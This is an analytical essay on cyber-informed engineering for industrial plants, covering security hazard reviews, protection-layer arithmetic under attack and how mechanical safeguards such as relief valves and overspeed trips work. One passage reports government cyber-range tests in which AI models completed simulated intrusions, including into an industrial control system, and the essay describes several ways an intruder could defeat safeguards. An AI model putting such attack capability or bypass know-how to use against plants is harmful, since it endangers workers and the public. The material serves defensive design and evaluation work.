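CCE is one way to apply cyber-informed engineering (CIE), a set of twelve design principles also from Idaho National Laboratory. Control Global's *Cyber-informed engineering protects proactively* quotes Sam Chanoski, a manager at the laboratory, calling CCE the first working application of CIE's principles to be widely used. CCE suits an organisation that wants to examine its worst events closely, usually in an existing plant. CIE is looser, and engineers can use it from the first sketch of a new plant. The laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* gives questions for each stage from concept to retirement but no fixed procedure, and the laboratory intends it to complement existing security standards.

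The principles of cyber-informed engineering are consequence-focused design, engineered controls, secure information architecture, design simplification, layered defences, active defence, interdependency evaluation, digital asset awareness, supply chain controls, planned resilience, engineering information control and organisational culture. CCE's first phase is a thorough version of consequence-focused design, and its second covers interdependencies, digital assets and suppliers. The data protection plan is a form of engineering information control.

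The fourth phase relies mostly on engineered controls. Wright and Sachs (2023), in *Engineering-In Cybersecurity*, rank the options using a hierarchy from workplace safety. Removing the digital dependency is best but rarely possible. Substituting something less open to abuse is second, followed by an engineered control that does not depend on a digital mechanism, then policies and procedures, and finally measures that only shield people from the result.

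Lampe and Gold (2025), in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, describe three kinds of engineered control. On the steam vessel, "direct replacement" could mean replacing the digital pressure loop with a mechanical regulator. A "redundancy mechanism" could be a pressure switch wired in series with the controller's output, so that the steam valve stays open only if both allow it. The relief valve is a "boundary mechanism", a physical limit that backs up the digital ones. Lampe and Gold concede that such controls are hard to scale because engineers design each one for a particular situation.

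A shared catalogue might reduce that difficulty. Idaho National Laboratory introduced its Engineered Controls Database in September 2025 with *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, a report on how to define and apply the controls, and released the data in January 2026 as the *Engineering Controls Database*. Conklin's University of Houston poster, *Use of Cyber-Informed Engineering for digital risk mitigation*, sorts engineered controls into six families: restrict, recognise, resist, redirect, restore and reconfigure. Only "restrict" removes the avenue of attack. The others help a plant notice an attack, withstand it, correct course, recover or learn from it.

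A reader looking for protection that software cannot command should therefore use the database with care. Conklin calls engineered controls non-digital, but the laboratory's summary describes them as acting at "the physical and algorithmic levels". Lampe and Gold also count defensive logic inside a controller as an engineered control, though they note that the logic itself can be attacked, for example through the supply chain. Such logic may be useful, but it fails the three-part test for a non-programmable device.

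The laboratory also wants official recognition for these controls. Organisations that follow NIST's Risk Management Framework have to account for a system's security controls to get authorisation to operate it. Lampe and Gold argue that these organisations should take credit for engineered controls as well as information security. Lampe (2026) put the case to NIST on 20 May 2026 in a talk titled *Improving Cybersecurity Risk Management for Industrial Control Systems through Cyber-Informed Engineering*. His themes included information security as a purely preventive function, a gap in NIST's families of controls, and a path forward for the institute. NIST's 2023 guide already mentions relief valves and similar devices, but Lampe wants them included in the catalogue that organisations use when seeking authorisation. The talk does not commit NIST to adding them.

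### Is the attacker already inside?

Assuming a breach is a design rule, like designing a bridge for a flood that may never come. It can still be a poor rule if attackers almost never get that far, because plants would then spend money on the wrong dangers.

Attackers can evidently get into control networks. *Restoring Trust*, a chapter of the laboratory's book on CCE, lists routes that remain open even where an operator believes its control network is isolated: firewalled links to the corporate network, remote access for vendors, memory sticks that carry patches and backups, and wiring shared by control and safety systems. Attackers used such access in the Ukrainian power cuts and Triton, and prosecutors' account of the 2025 break-in at a Ukrainian gas facility suggests that the attempts continue. But an attacker who enters a facility's systems is still far from holding every credential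 and knowing the process, and the known cases are too few to estimate how likely an ordinary plant is to be attacked next.

Recent tests of AI systems are more relevant to the attacker's skill. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models in cyber ranges, simulated networks where the model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved to custom ranges because the usual hacking puzzles were too simple and represented defenders' monitoring poorly. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network, and another, Cooling Tower, an industrial control system.

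Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. It was the second model to do so, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. At that point no model had finished Cooling Tower. Soon afterwards, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, the institute recorded in an update of 13 May 2026 that Claude Mythos had completed Cooling Tower in about 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Tech Jack Solutions is a secondary source and labels its figures provisional until it can check them against the institute's own publication.

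If the figure is right, a success rate of three in ten is high for an attacker who can keep trying. Five independent attempts at that rate would give an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). Real attempts are not independent, since a failure may alert the operators. But operators may not recognise a failed attack, as happened with the first Triton trip.

A simulation also leaves out much of what CCE assumes an attacker knows. Finishing Cooling Tower does not show that a model could learn which valve matters in a particular refinery, or how large its relief valves are. The laboratory's teams need a whole phase to collect such facts with the owner's help. The result does weaken the belief that only a state could supply the technical skill. Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE)* first described the method as a way to stop even "top-tier, highly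 resourced adversaries". If a model can do much of the work, an attacker with less money may come close to that description.

### Likelihoods, cost and results

CCE ranks events by their consequences and leaves the probability of an attack out of the score. This looks incomplete to a safety engineer, because conventional hazard analysis multiplies an accident's severity by its expected frequency. A plant that ignores frequency could spend its whole budget to prevent an attack that nobody will ever attempt.

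In *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks*, Wright, Everett and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual probabilities describe chance, whereas an attack is a sequence of deliberate steps. Analysts often dismiss an accident that needs several independent failures as too unlikely, but an attacker can cause all of them together. Wright and colleagues would judge such scenarios by feasibility and give "no or low credit" to any safeguard an attacker could reach.

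If the steam vessel's safety controller and relief valve each fail on 1 demand in 100, and the failures are unrelated, both fail together on 1 demand in 10,000. Once an attacker has disabled the controller, only the relief valve is left, and the chance of failure rises to 1 in 100. The valve's reliability still counts because nobody can change it over a network.

This answers the objection about individual safeguards better than the one about budgets. Managers can learn from feasibility what could happen, but they still have to choose between paying for a float switch and paying for something else. They can ask how likely an attack would have to be for the protection to pay for itself. Take the turbine's $42 million loss and an invented protection that costs $100,000 and lasts twenty years. Ignoring interest, it pays for itself if the yearly chance of such an attack is above about 1 in 8,400.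 If it cost $10 million, the chance would have to be above 1 in 84. Managers can approve the cheap device without a real forecast, but for the expensive one they need at least a rough view of the threat. The fourth phase provides some of this by considering known attack techniques and difficulty.

Ed Suhler of Mission Secure, another licensee, told Industrial Cyber that a full project for a federal programme might occupy dozens of people for a year or more. A town's water company cannot do that. Suhler's firm often skips ranking the consequences, because operators usually already know what could go wrong and how bad it would be. Turner describes a "CCE Lite" that keeps the first and last phases and replaces much of the middle with assumptions drawn from similar sites.

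Shortening the middle steps, mapping and targeting, also has a drawback, because they are how a team discovers that two safety functions share a workstation, or that a vendor's update reaches every pump. A small site with one obvious danger may lose little by leaving them out, since a float switch helps keep a tank from overfilling however the attacker got in. A refinery has too many connections to leave them out. Suhler and Turner both sell such services, which gives them an interest in a lighter version, but the practical problem they describe is real.

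The complaint that little evidence shows the method works is harder to answer. Oberhaus reports that the laboratory began the method in 2016 with $300,000 of its own research money, and that federal funding has passed $40 million since 2018. Researchers have carried out more than 35 training and security engagements with utilities and defence installations, and 11 companies hold licences. These figures measure activity rather than results. Oberhaus does say that the first trial, with the utility Florida Power and Light, succeeded and fundamentally changed how the company operated its digital systems, but he does not say what the company changed or how anyone tested it afterwards.

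Turner acknowledged in the same Industrial Cyber article that there is "not much public information" on success or failure, and took the continuing work in the electricity industry as a sign that the method is producing results. That is weak evidence, since organisations continue programmes for many reasons. Secrecy is part of the reason for the gap, because a detailed success story would give attackers the kind of information that the data protection plan is meant to guard. Successes are also difficult to count because nothing happens when a protection works. The laboratory could still publish anonymous totals of the high-consequence events its teams found, how many ended with a protection instead of a mitigation, and how many a test attack could still cause a year later.

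## Where does a plant need protection that software cannot command?

A full CCE project can occupy dozens of people for a year, but most plants that handle dangerous chemicals already have a process hazard analysis (PHA), which covers much of the same ground. In a PHA, operators, engineers and safety specialists go through the plant section by section. They ask what would happen if a flow stopped or a pressure rose, and write down the cause, the worst result and the safeguards. American rules require plants to revalidate the study every five years. However, the team mostly considers breakdowns and mistakes, and seldom considers that someone might cause an accident on purpose.

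### Rereading the hazard study

*Security process hazard analysis review* (Marszal, 2016) describes a second pass through the same study that also considers attackers. Marszal and McGlone expanded it into a book, *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity* (2019). Both work for Kenexis, a consultancy that carries out safety studies.

For each accident scenario, the analyst asks whether an intruder in control of the plant's computers could produce the cause. An intruder could close a control valve, for example, but could not make an operator's hand-cranked bypass valve turn. If the intruder could produce the cause, the analyst checks whether they could also defeat each safeguard. Control loops and programmable trips are vulnerable, and so are operators' responses to alarms, because an intruder can suppress the alarm. Relief valves are not vulnerable in this way. The analyst clears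 the scenario if it has at least one safeguard that the intruder could not defeat.

If a severe outcome has no non-programmable safeguard against it, the company can add one. Otherwise it has to give that part of the control system a security level from 1 to 4, as defined in the ISA/IEC 62443 standards for industrial cybersecurity. Level 1 is meant to protect against casual snooping, and level 4 against well-funded attackers who know industrial control systems.

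Marszal's example is a reactor that removes impurities from a chemical by reacting them with hydrogen over several beds of catalyst. The reaction gives off heat, so cool hydrogen flows in between the beds. If the valve on this cooling stream shuts, the next bed heats up and the reaction speeds up, making more heat until the vessel and its pipes melt open. The study lists two alarms that call for an operator's response and an automatic trip as safeguards. An intruder could shut the valve, freeze the operator's display at its last good reading and stop the trip from acting.

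In one version of the example, a fire could kill one person. The company's risk table then assigns security level 2, which the plant can reach by familiar means. In the other version, a toxic cloud could kill several people outside the fence, and the table assigns level 4, which few plants could reach without expensive changes. No relief valve can stop this accident, because the danger is temperature, and a stronger vessel would not help, because the runaway has no upper limit.

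Marszal's solution is an analog copy of the trip, which he calls a "mimic". A second temperature sensor in the same fitting feeds a plain analog transmitter, which turns the temperature into an electric current. When the current passes a fixed value, a relay cuts the power to the solenoid on the shutdown valve, and the valve closes. No part of this circuit accepts commands. The mimic shares its shutdown valve with the digital trip, so both fail if the valve sticks. It protects well against an attacker but adds much less protection against random faults.

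A plant often has a choice of devices. In the slide presentation *Security PHA Review*, Marszal considers an oil pipeline where an attacker overrides the high-pressure shutdown and the displays, closes a valve downstream of the pump and waits for the pipe to burst. The company could aim for security level 3. It could also install pipe that withstands the highest pressure the pump can produce, a relief line back to the pump's inlet, a relay that stops the motor when its current is abnormal, or a mimic.

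The method is cheap and needs no estimate of how often attackers strike. Marszal and McGlone write that in a plant designed this way, a well-trained attacker at an operator's station with full access could shut the process down but could not do any physical damage. That would be true only if the hazard study had found every route to an accident and every non-programmable device worked. Wright and colleagues complain that analysts dismiss combined failures as too unlikely, and a review that starts from an ordinary hazard study will also miss them.

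### Multiplying the layers

Plants commonly use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide whether a scenario has enough safeguards. The analyst estimates how often the cause occurs, multiplies that frequency by each layer's probability of failure on demand, and compares the result with the highest frequency the company will tolerate.

In this example, a reactor's contents give off heat, which cooling water carries away. If the water stops, the temperature and pressure climb until the vessel bursts. The relief valve is assumed to be large enough to prevent this. The figures below are illustrative, although an AIChE screening table also uses 0.01 for a relief valve. In the attack columns, an intruder stops the coolant and disables the alarm and safety system once in 100 years.

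| | Random faults | Attack, with relief valve | Attack, no relief valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of coolant | 0.1 a year | 0.01 a year | 0.01 a year |
| Alarm and operator fail | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety system fails | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |
| Vessel bursts | 0.000001 a year | 0.0001 a year | 0.01 a year |

If the company tolerates one burst in a million years, the plant meets that limit for random faults. In this example, attacks are a tenth as frequent as ordinary coolant failures, but they burst the vessel a hundred times as often. Without the relief valve, every successful attack destroys the reactor.

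The probability that the coolant stops (A) and the safety system also fails (B) is P(A) × P(B) only if the two faults are independent. Otherwise, P(B) has to be replaced by the probability of B given A. An attacker who has just stopped the coolant wants the safety system to fail and will keep working on it, so that probability may be close to 1. *Securing Automated Safeguards from Cyberattacks* (O'Brien, 2023) makes the same point about control interlocks, alarms and safety functions.

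The relief valve's probability of failure on demand stays at 0.01, as the steam vessel's did, because no command can reach its spring. There are two exceptions. Maintenance records are usually on a computer, so an intruder who reads that the valve is stuck or overdue for testing can attack then. An attacker can also put more demand on the valve than it was designed to handle, for example by stopping the coolant while holding the feed and heating valves wide open.

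A reviewer following Marszal would clear this reactor because it has a relief valve, but the arithmetic puts it a hundred times over the target. Meeting the target would take either a second non-programmable device as good as the first or successful attacks no more than once in 10,000 years. Deciding whether one device is enough requires some estimate of how often attacks succeed. Marszal and McGlone would reply that nobody can define the frequency of deliberate acts, which is why they choose security levels from the consequence alone. They are right that "once in 100 years" is a guess, but a method that leaves out any such guess in effect assumes that one device is always enough.

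The review's opening question can also miss attacks that only disable safeguards. Suppose an operator mistakenly closes a hand valve on the cooling line once in ten years. The reviewer would skip this scenario, since no command can turn a hand valve. But intruders could disable the alarm and the safety system and wait for the mistake, as the Triton implant would have let them do. If intruders do this once in 100 years and nobody notices for a year, the mistake has about a 1 in 10 chance of happening within that year. The reactor would then lose its cooling with only the relief valve left about once in 1,000 years, and would burst about once in 100,000 years, ten times more often than the company tolerates. The reviewer should therefore check the safeguards even when no command can cause the initial fault.

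### Devices that are only partly out of reach

Some devices that look mechanical depend on something an attacker can command. If *p* is the device's ordinary probability of failure on demand and *g* is the chance that an attacker can defeat it by command, its factor under attack is

*g* + (1 − *g*) × *p*

With *p* = 0.01, the factor is 0.01 when *g* = 0 and 0.109 when *g* = 0.1, so a 10% chance of a way in makes the device about eleven times less useful. Three common arrangements show where *g* comes from.

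If a relay circuit takes its reading from a digital transmitter that can be rescaled remotely, an attacker can move the trip point. The two published designs for the mimic get their readings differently. In Marszal's article, the relay has its own analog transmitter. Marszal and McGlone's book describes a simpler version that splits the signal from the transmitter the digital trip already uses, and calls it hack-proof. That is true only if the transmitter accepts no remote settings. Otherwise, one change to the transmitter defeats both the digital trip and the mimic.

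A relief valve may sit behind an isolation valve, which lets staff remove the relief valve for repair. If the control system can drive the isolation valve's motor, one command cuts the relief valve off from the vessel, and *g* is close to 1 for anyone who controls that system. The book defines a hackable component as one whose program a hostile person can alter. The relief valve is not hackable by that definition, so a reviewer who looks at it alone will clear the scenario. When Marszal and McGlone examine causes, they check whether a bypass valve is hand-cranked or driven by the control system, and reviewers need to check isolation valves in the same way. If the isolation valve is hand-operated and staff lock it open, *g* returns to 0.01 plus the chance that someone left the valve shut after a repair.

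The third arrangement is a hardwired trip that acts through a valve positioner, the device on a control valve that adjusts the air supply until the valve reaches the position set by the controller. Many positioners are now small computers with adjustable settings for direction and travel. If the trip cuts the positioner's signal and relies on the positioner to close the valve, an attacker who has changed those settings may be able to keep the valve partly open. The trip is much better if its relay cuts power to a solenoid between the positioner and the valve's actuator, because the valve then closes whatever the positioner is doing, as in Marszal's mimic.

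### Credit for well-secured programmable systems

Giving the safety system a failure probability of 1 under attack may be too harsh. An intruder who controls the coolant valve has not necessarily reached the safety controllers, and good separation makes that step harder. Siemens, which sells safety systems, notes that plants may credit them with reducing risk by as much as a factor of 1,000. If an attacker has a 1 in 20 chance of getting into the safety system, *g* in the same formula is 0.05, and the system can reduce the risk from attack by a factor of 20 at most, however reliable its hardware is. That is still worth having, because on the cooled reactor, with *p* at 0.01, it would cut bursts caused by attack from 1 in 10,000 years to about 1 in 170,000.

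Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, calculated the trade-off between security and reliability for a simulated chemical reactor with real control equipment at Qatar University. For an overflow, they set a tolerable frequency of once in a million years and assumed one attack every 100 years. If they ignored attacks, the safety system could fail on no more than 1 demand in 113. With attacks included and a perfectly secure safety system, the limit was 1 in 117. It tightened to 1 in 500 when they allowed a 0.3% chance that an attacker breaks into the safety system directly and a 4.3% chance of entry through a compromised control system.

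Reliable hardware also cannot make up for security below a certain minimum. In their example, if the chance of a direct break-in exceeds about 1 in 149, no safety system can meet the target, even one whose hardware never fails. Near that limit, small errors in the estimate greatly change the answer. The estimates came from the team's penetration tests and a public database of vulnerabilities, and the team acknowledges that researchers have no agreed data for such figures.

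Their example also assumes, generously, that staff under attack notice the rising level and isolate the reactor by hand nine times out of ten. An attacker who falsifies the display could prevent that. Without the operators, the remaining protection is the safety system and the dike around the reactor, which has a failure probability of 0.01. With the 4.3% figure, the accident would then happen more than four times as often as the target allows. The dike, like the relief valve on the cooled reactor, is protection that no command can remove.

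The main international standard for safety systems in process plants, IEC 61511, leaves room for credit of this kind. It now requires a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system, according to an article from the International Society of Automation (ISA). The society's 2017 technical report, ISA-TR84.00.09, sets out a procedure that includes finding the scenarios in which the initiating event and every barrier are "hackable". This step is the core of Marszal's review. Neither the standard nor the report requires a plant to respond with a non-programmable device. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* (2018) pointed out that IEC 61511 and its American counterpart allowed the control and safety systems to share a network.

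According to Marszal and McGlone, American state laws require relief valves on virtually all pressure vessels. A plant that follows these laws already has a non-programmable layer of protection against many bursts, so a review is more likely to find gaps involving temperature, as in the hydrogen reactor.

In those gaps, the case for relying on a secured programmable system is strongest when the outcome is moderate, because an error in *g* then does less harm. The case is weak when an accident could kill many people. If someone finds a new flaw in a widely used safety controller, *g* may jump overnight from 0.01 to nearly 1 at every plant that uses it, and the owners may not know. Faults in relief valves, by contrast, develop at each plant separately, and staff can find them by testing.

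A plant with a non-programmable device still needs ordinary security, since an attacker can still stop production or ruin a batch. McGlone's *How to Quickly Determine if Safety Functions are Vulnerable* tells plants to continue their normal cybersecurity assessments and says the review it describes is not meant to protect everything.

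## How do relief valves, rupture discs, overspeed trips and hardwired interlocks work?

The relief valve protects the cooled reactor only if the valve opens at the right pressure and releases vapour at least as fast as the reaction makes it. Both depend on dimensions that engineers choose before the plant runs. A spring, the thickness of a metal sheet, the size of a hole or the route of a wire determines what a non-programmable device will do.

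Relief valves, rupture discs, overspeed trips and hardwired interlocks have to move, burst or switch when something goes wrong. A passive limit, such as a pump too weak to burst the pipe it feeds, doesn't have to act because it keeps the process from reaching the dangerous state.

### A spring against the pressure

In a spring-loaded relief valve, a spring presses a disc down over an opening in the vessel or its pipework. The contents push up on the disc with a force equal to their pressure times the area of the disc exposed to them.

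Suppose the opening on the steam vessel measures 5 square centimetres. Each bar of pressure exerts 10 newtons on each square centimetre, so at the normal 6 bar the upward force is 300 newtons. A technician has tightened the spring until it presses down with 500 newtons, which keeps the valve shut. The two forces are equal at 10 bar, the valve's set pressure, and any further rise lifts the disc.

The spring's force depends on how far an adjusting screw compresses it. If the force rises by 50 newtons for each millimetre of compression, and one turn of the screw compresses the spring by one millimetre, each turn changes the set pressure by 1 bar. To change the setting, someone has to go to the valve and turn the screw with a spanner or fit a different spring.

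Valves for gas and vapour usually open with a pop. Once the disc lifts, the escaping vapour also pushes on its wider rim, and the extra force drives the disc further up. (Engineers call the distance it travels the lift.) Because the vapour is now pushing on a larger area, the pressure has to fall some way below 10 bar before the spring can push the disc back onto its seat.

Relief valves can leak before they open. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's course manual *Pressure Safety* (2026), metal seats stay tight up to about 80 to 85% of the set pressure, and soft seats, such as silicone, up to 90 to 95%. A metal-seated valve on the steam vessel could start to leak at about 8 bar, the pressure at which the safety system trips.

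The pressure can also rise somewhat above the set pressure while the valve is open. IChemE, Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, publishes limits as percentages of the vessel's maximum allowable working pressure. A single valve may open at up to 100%, and the pressure may then reach 110%. With several valves the limit is 116%, and in a fire it is 121%. The pressure in the 10 bar vessel may therefore reach 11 bar during an ordinary release and 12.1 bar in a fire, and its designers have to make it strong enough for that.

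### How big the valve has to be

If a relief valve is too small, pressure can keep rising even after it opens on time, because more fluid comes in than the valve can let out. SLAC, a US physics laboratory, tells designers to work from the highest pressure the source can deliver, and warns that no fixed formula suits every system.

In an example from Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Overpressure Protection Evaluation Guide* (2025), a cylinder holds nitrogen at 2,265 pounds per square inch (psi), or about 156 bar. A regulator, which is a valve that lowers the pressure, feeds the gas to equipment built for 50 psi. If the regulator sticks open, the flow through it depends on its flow coefficient, a measure of how easily fluid gets through. With a coefficient of 0.02, the flow is 27.44 cubic feet a minute, and a relief valve that passes about 53 cubic feet a minute is large enough. With a coefficient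 of 0.06, the flow is 82.32 cubic feet a minute, more than the same relief valve can pass.

The flow in these figures is 1,372 times the coefficient, so the relief valve can cope with a regulator whose coefficient is up to about 0.039. If someone later fits a larger regulator, the relief valve can no longer handle the worst flow, even though the valve itself hasn't changed. The laboratory's remedies are to add a second relief valve or to put a plate with a 0.035-inch hole ahead of the regulator. The plate cuts the worst flow to 38.42.

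The steam vessel's worst inflow occurs when the steam valve is fully open and the outlet is blocked. An attacker or a malfunctioning controller could command both, so engineers should size the relief valve for that inflow.

The Los Alamos examples cover one fault at a time, but an attacker can cause more than one. In another example, a control valve feeds steam at 85 psi to a system built for 50 psi, and a hand-operated bypass around the valve is no larger than the valve itself. The relief valve has to handle either the control valve failing open or a technician opening the bypass during maintenance, but not both at once. If the technician forgets to close the bypass and an attacker then opens the control valve fully, up to twice as much steam can flow as through the control valve alone. The guide tells designers to consider faults that stay hidden until something else goes wrong, but its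 examples do not work through any.

A valve much larger than needed relieves the pressure so quickly that it shuts, the pressure returns, and it opens again, over and over. This chatter can destroy the valve. For a compressor that delivers at most 139 cubic feet a minute, Los Alamos chooses a quarter-inch valve that passes 175. The one-inch version of the same valve would pass 659. Friction in a narrow inlet pipe can also cause chatter, because the pressure at the valve drops as soon as vapour flows. AIChE advises keeping this pressure loss below 3% of the set pressure, and puts excessive inlet loss first among the common deficiencies of relief systems, ahead of undersized valves.

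A closed isolation valve would stop the relief valve from working, so IChemE wants every valve in the relief path locked open. ASME's *Section VIII — Division 1 Nonmandatory Appendix M* (2010), guidance from the American engineering society that writes the pressure vessel code, requires mechanical locks as well as written procedures and training.

Solid material can also block the path between a vessel and its relief device, which then cannot relieve the pressure. Los Alamos used a vessel filled with nitrogen at 600 to 1,000 psi to force epoxy into metal samples. Epoxy spilled from two cups and hardened in the bottom of the vessel, blocking the opening used for filling and venting. Workers could not vent the vessel, and the gauges, which were not mounted on it, no longer showed its pressure. When workers forced the lid open, the pressure escaped violently. The operation had run for about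 30 years without an incident, and the laboratory had fitted new relief devices in 2012.

### A disc that bursts once

A rupture disc is a thin domed sheet of metal clamped in a pipe. In the simplest kind, the pressure pushes into the hollow side of the dome and stretches the metal until it tears. For a thin dome,

burst pressure ≈ 2 × strength × thickness ÷ radius of curvature

A rupture disc 0.1 millimetres thick, with a radius of 100 millimetres and a strength of 500 newtons per square millimetre, bursts at 1 newton per square millimetre, or 10 bar. The disc has no adjusting screw, so changing the burst pressure requires unbolting the pipe and fitting another disc. Corrosion thins the disc and heat weakens it, and both make it burst at a lower pressure.

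A reverse-acting disc has its dome facing the pressure, which compresses the metal instead of stretching it. At the burst pressure the dome buckles, snaps through to the other side and opens along scored lines. According to Continental Disc Corporation's *CDC Product Selection Guide* (2020), these discs use thicker metal, last longer under pulsating pressure and can operate at up to 95% of their stamped burst pressure. A disc installed backwards may not burst at the stamped pressure.

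Buyers also have to allow for variation in burst pressure. BS&B's *Rupture Disk Device Quick Reference Guide* lists discs with manufacturing ranges of 0, 5 or 10%, which is how far the stamped pressure may be from the pressure ordered. If the steam vessel's owner orders a 10 bar disc with a 10% range, the disc may arrive stamped 9 bar. With a 5% burst tolerance, it could burst at 8.55 bar. If the maker recommends operating at no more than 90% of the stamped pressure, the operating limit would be 8.1 bar, barely above the pressure at which the safety system trips.

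A rupture disc limits pressure much as a relief valve does, but it cannot close again after it bursts. The contents keep escaping until the vessel is empty or someone isolates it, and the plant stays shut down until someone fits a new disc. An attacker who can raise the pressure can deliberately cause that release and outage, although the vessel survives.

Many plants put a rupture disc under a relief valve. The disc keeps corrosive vapour off the valve and prevents small leaks through it, and the valve closes again after a release. The disc should be a type that opens without shedding fragments, which could jam the valve.

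The space between the two devices needs a gauge or a vent. A disc bursts at a set difference in pressure across it, so if a pinhole lets 3 bar build up behind a 10 bar disc, the disc will not burst until the vessel reaches 13 bar.

### A weight in the turbine shaft

A steam turbine that drives a generator normally turns at a speed fixed by the power grid. If the generator suddenly loses its connection, the steam that was making electricity speeds up the rotor instead. The force on the blades grows with the square of the speed, and above a certain speed they break off and can fly through the casing. EPRI's *Turbine Overspeed Trip Modernization* (2006), from the American electricity industry's research institute, describes the mechanical device that guards against this. A weight sits slightly off centre in an extension of the shaft, and a spring holds it in. The outward force on the weight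 is

force = mass × (rotation speed)² × distance from the axis

The trip speed is typically about 110% of normal speed. The outward force on the weight rises with the square of the speed, so it is 21% greater at the trip speed (1.1² = 1.21). For example, if a turbine normally runs at 1,800 revolutions per minute (rpm) and has a 100-gram weight whose centre is 10 millimetres from the axis, the force is about 35.5 newtons at normal speed and 43 newtons at the trip speed of 1,980 rpm. A technician adjusts the spring to hold the weight with a force of 43 newtons.

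The weight moves abruptly because, as it moves away from the axis, the outward force on it grows faster than the spring's resistance. Each millimetre of movement adds 4.3 newtons of outward force. If the spring's resistance grows by only 3 newtons per millimetre, the net outward force grows by 1.3 newtons per millimetre, and the weight quickly moves out as far as it can go. With a spring stiffer than 4.3 newtons per millimetre, the weight would move out gradually as the speed rose and would reach the trigger late.

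The steam then stops in four steps:

1. The weight strikes a trigger beside the shaft, which opens the mechanical trip valve and drains hydraulic fluid.
2. The loss of fluid makes a lockout valve drain the master trip valve.
3. The master trip valve drains the line whose pressure holds the steam stop valves open.
4. Springs, helped by the flow of steam, shut the stop valves, and the rotor coasts down.

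The rotor keeps accelerating while this happens. If it gains 10% of its normal speed every second and the valves take 0.3 seconds to close, it peaks at about 113%. Large nuclear turbines also need valves that close further downstream, because steam stored between the high-pressure and low-pressure stages can overspeed the rotor by itself.

The device limits only speed. Its setting changes if someone adjusts the spring, and it can drift as the spring ages or dirt gets in the weight's path. According to EPRI, the trip speed can vary by up to 50 rpm either way, so the turbine in the example might trip anywhere from 1,930 to 2,030 rpm.

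The weight in a mechanical overspeed trip cannot stop the turbine if the fluid does not drain or the stop valves stick. Electronic overspeed trips usually close the same stop valves, so the two systems are independent only up to those valves. On 9 November 1991, the turbine at Salem Unit 2, an American nuclear power plant, oversped and suffered damage that kept the plant shut for six months. Ornstein, in *Operating Experience Feedback Report* (1995), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traces the event to three solenoid valves in the protection system that failed together. Ornstein also lists, among the causes of other malfunctions, plants disabling protective equipment for a test without providing a backup.

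### A circuit that needs current to keep running

In the electronic trips that EPRI describes, an electric current holds the solenoid valves shut. If the current stops for any reason, the valves open, the fluid drains and the turbine trips. Most hardwired interlocks also let equipment run only while current flows.

A hardwired interlock for the steam vessel could have a pressure limit of 9 bar, between the safety system's trip at 8 and the relief valve at 10. Current takes this path:

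supply → stop button → pressure switch → float switch → reset button → relay coil → return

The stop button's contacts stay closed until someone presses it. The pressure switch works much like the relief valve, since the pressure pushes a flexible diaphragm against a spring, but the movement separates two electrical contacts. The float switch stays closed while liquid covers the steam coil. When an operator presses the reset button, current reaches the relay coil, a magnet that pulls the relay's contacts closed. One of these contacts bridges the reset button, so the operator can let go. Another is part of a second path:

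supply → relay contact → controller's contact → solenoid valve → return

The solenoid valve supplies the air that holds the steam valve open. Because the two contacts are in series, the controller can shut off the steam by itself but cannot turn it on by itself.

At 9 bar the pressure switch opens, the coil loses its current and a spring separates the relay's contacts. The solenoid valve closes, the air escapes and the steam valve shuts. When the pressure falls, the pressure switch closes again, but the steam stays off until someone presses the reset button, because the contact that bridged the button is now open. If the designer lets the controller reset the circuit too, a compromised controller can turn the steam back on after every trip.

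A broken wire or a blown fuse only causes a spurious trip. The dangerous faults are those that keep the current flowing, such as a relay contact that welds shut. Designers can guard against that with a second relay whose contact is in series with the first. A wire across the pressure switch's terminals also disables the trip, and maintenance staff sometimes fit one and forget to remove it. Someone has to adjust the switch with a screwdriver to change the trip point, or move wires to change the logic.

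A time delay in an interlock can give software a way to defeat it. Suppose the vessel also has a pump that circulates the liquid, and a flow switch that stops the steam if the flow fails. The flow switch is open when the pump starts, so a designer might add a timer that bridges it for the first ten seconds. If the controller can restart the pump, it can also restart the timer, so an attacker could keep the switch bridged by restarting the pump every few seconds. Keeping the steam off until the flow switch closes is safer and needs no timer.

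An interlock limits only what its switch measures, and it can act only on the equipment in its circuit. Cutting the power is also wrong for some equipment. It makes a steam valve safe, but it stops lubricating oil pumps that need to keep running. The steam turbine in Idaho National Laboratory's scoring example was wrecked because its oil pumps did not run.

### Limits that never have to act

Los Alamos calls relief devices passive because they need no outside power, and it also calls flow-restricting plates passive. But a relief valve can stick when it is needed, while the small hole in a plate always limits flow. Such a fixed limit also has no reaction time and cannot cause a spurious trip. Its disadvantage is that it restricts flow even when a larger flow would be useful and safe.

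| Passive limit | What it bounds | What it still allows | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orifice plate (a plate with a small hole) | Rate of flow | Full source pressure, given time | A larger hole, erosion, an open bypass line |
| Mechanical stop on a valve | How far the valve opens or closes | Flow at the stop position | Moving the stop, an open bypass line |
| Small pump or motor | Highest pressure or flow it can produce | Anything up to that | A larger impeller, a faster drive, a second pump |
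| Strong vessel | Whether pressure can burst it | The high pressure itself | Corrosion, heat, a stronger source |

Liquid flow through an orifice is proportional to the hole's area and to the square root of the pressure difference across it. Halving the diameter cuts the flow to a quarter, while doubling the pressure difference raises it by only 41%. An orifice plate slows the filling of a closed vessel, but the vessel eventually reaches the source pressure, so Los Alamos pairs the plate on its nitrogen cylinder with a relief valve. The plate must also withstand the source pressure, and a brass plate rated at 2,000 psi would not be strong enough for that cylinder.

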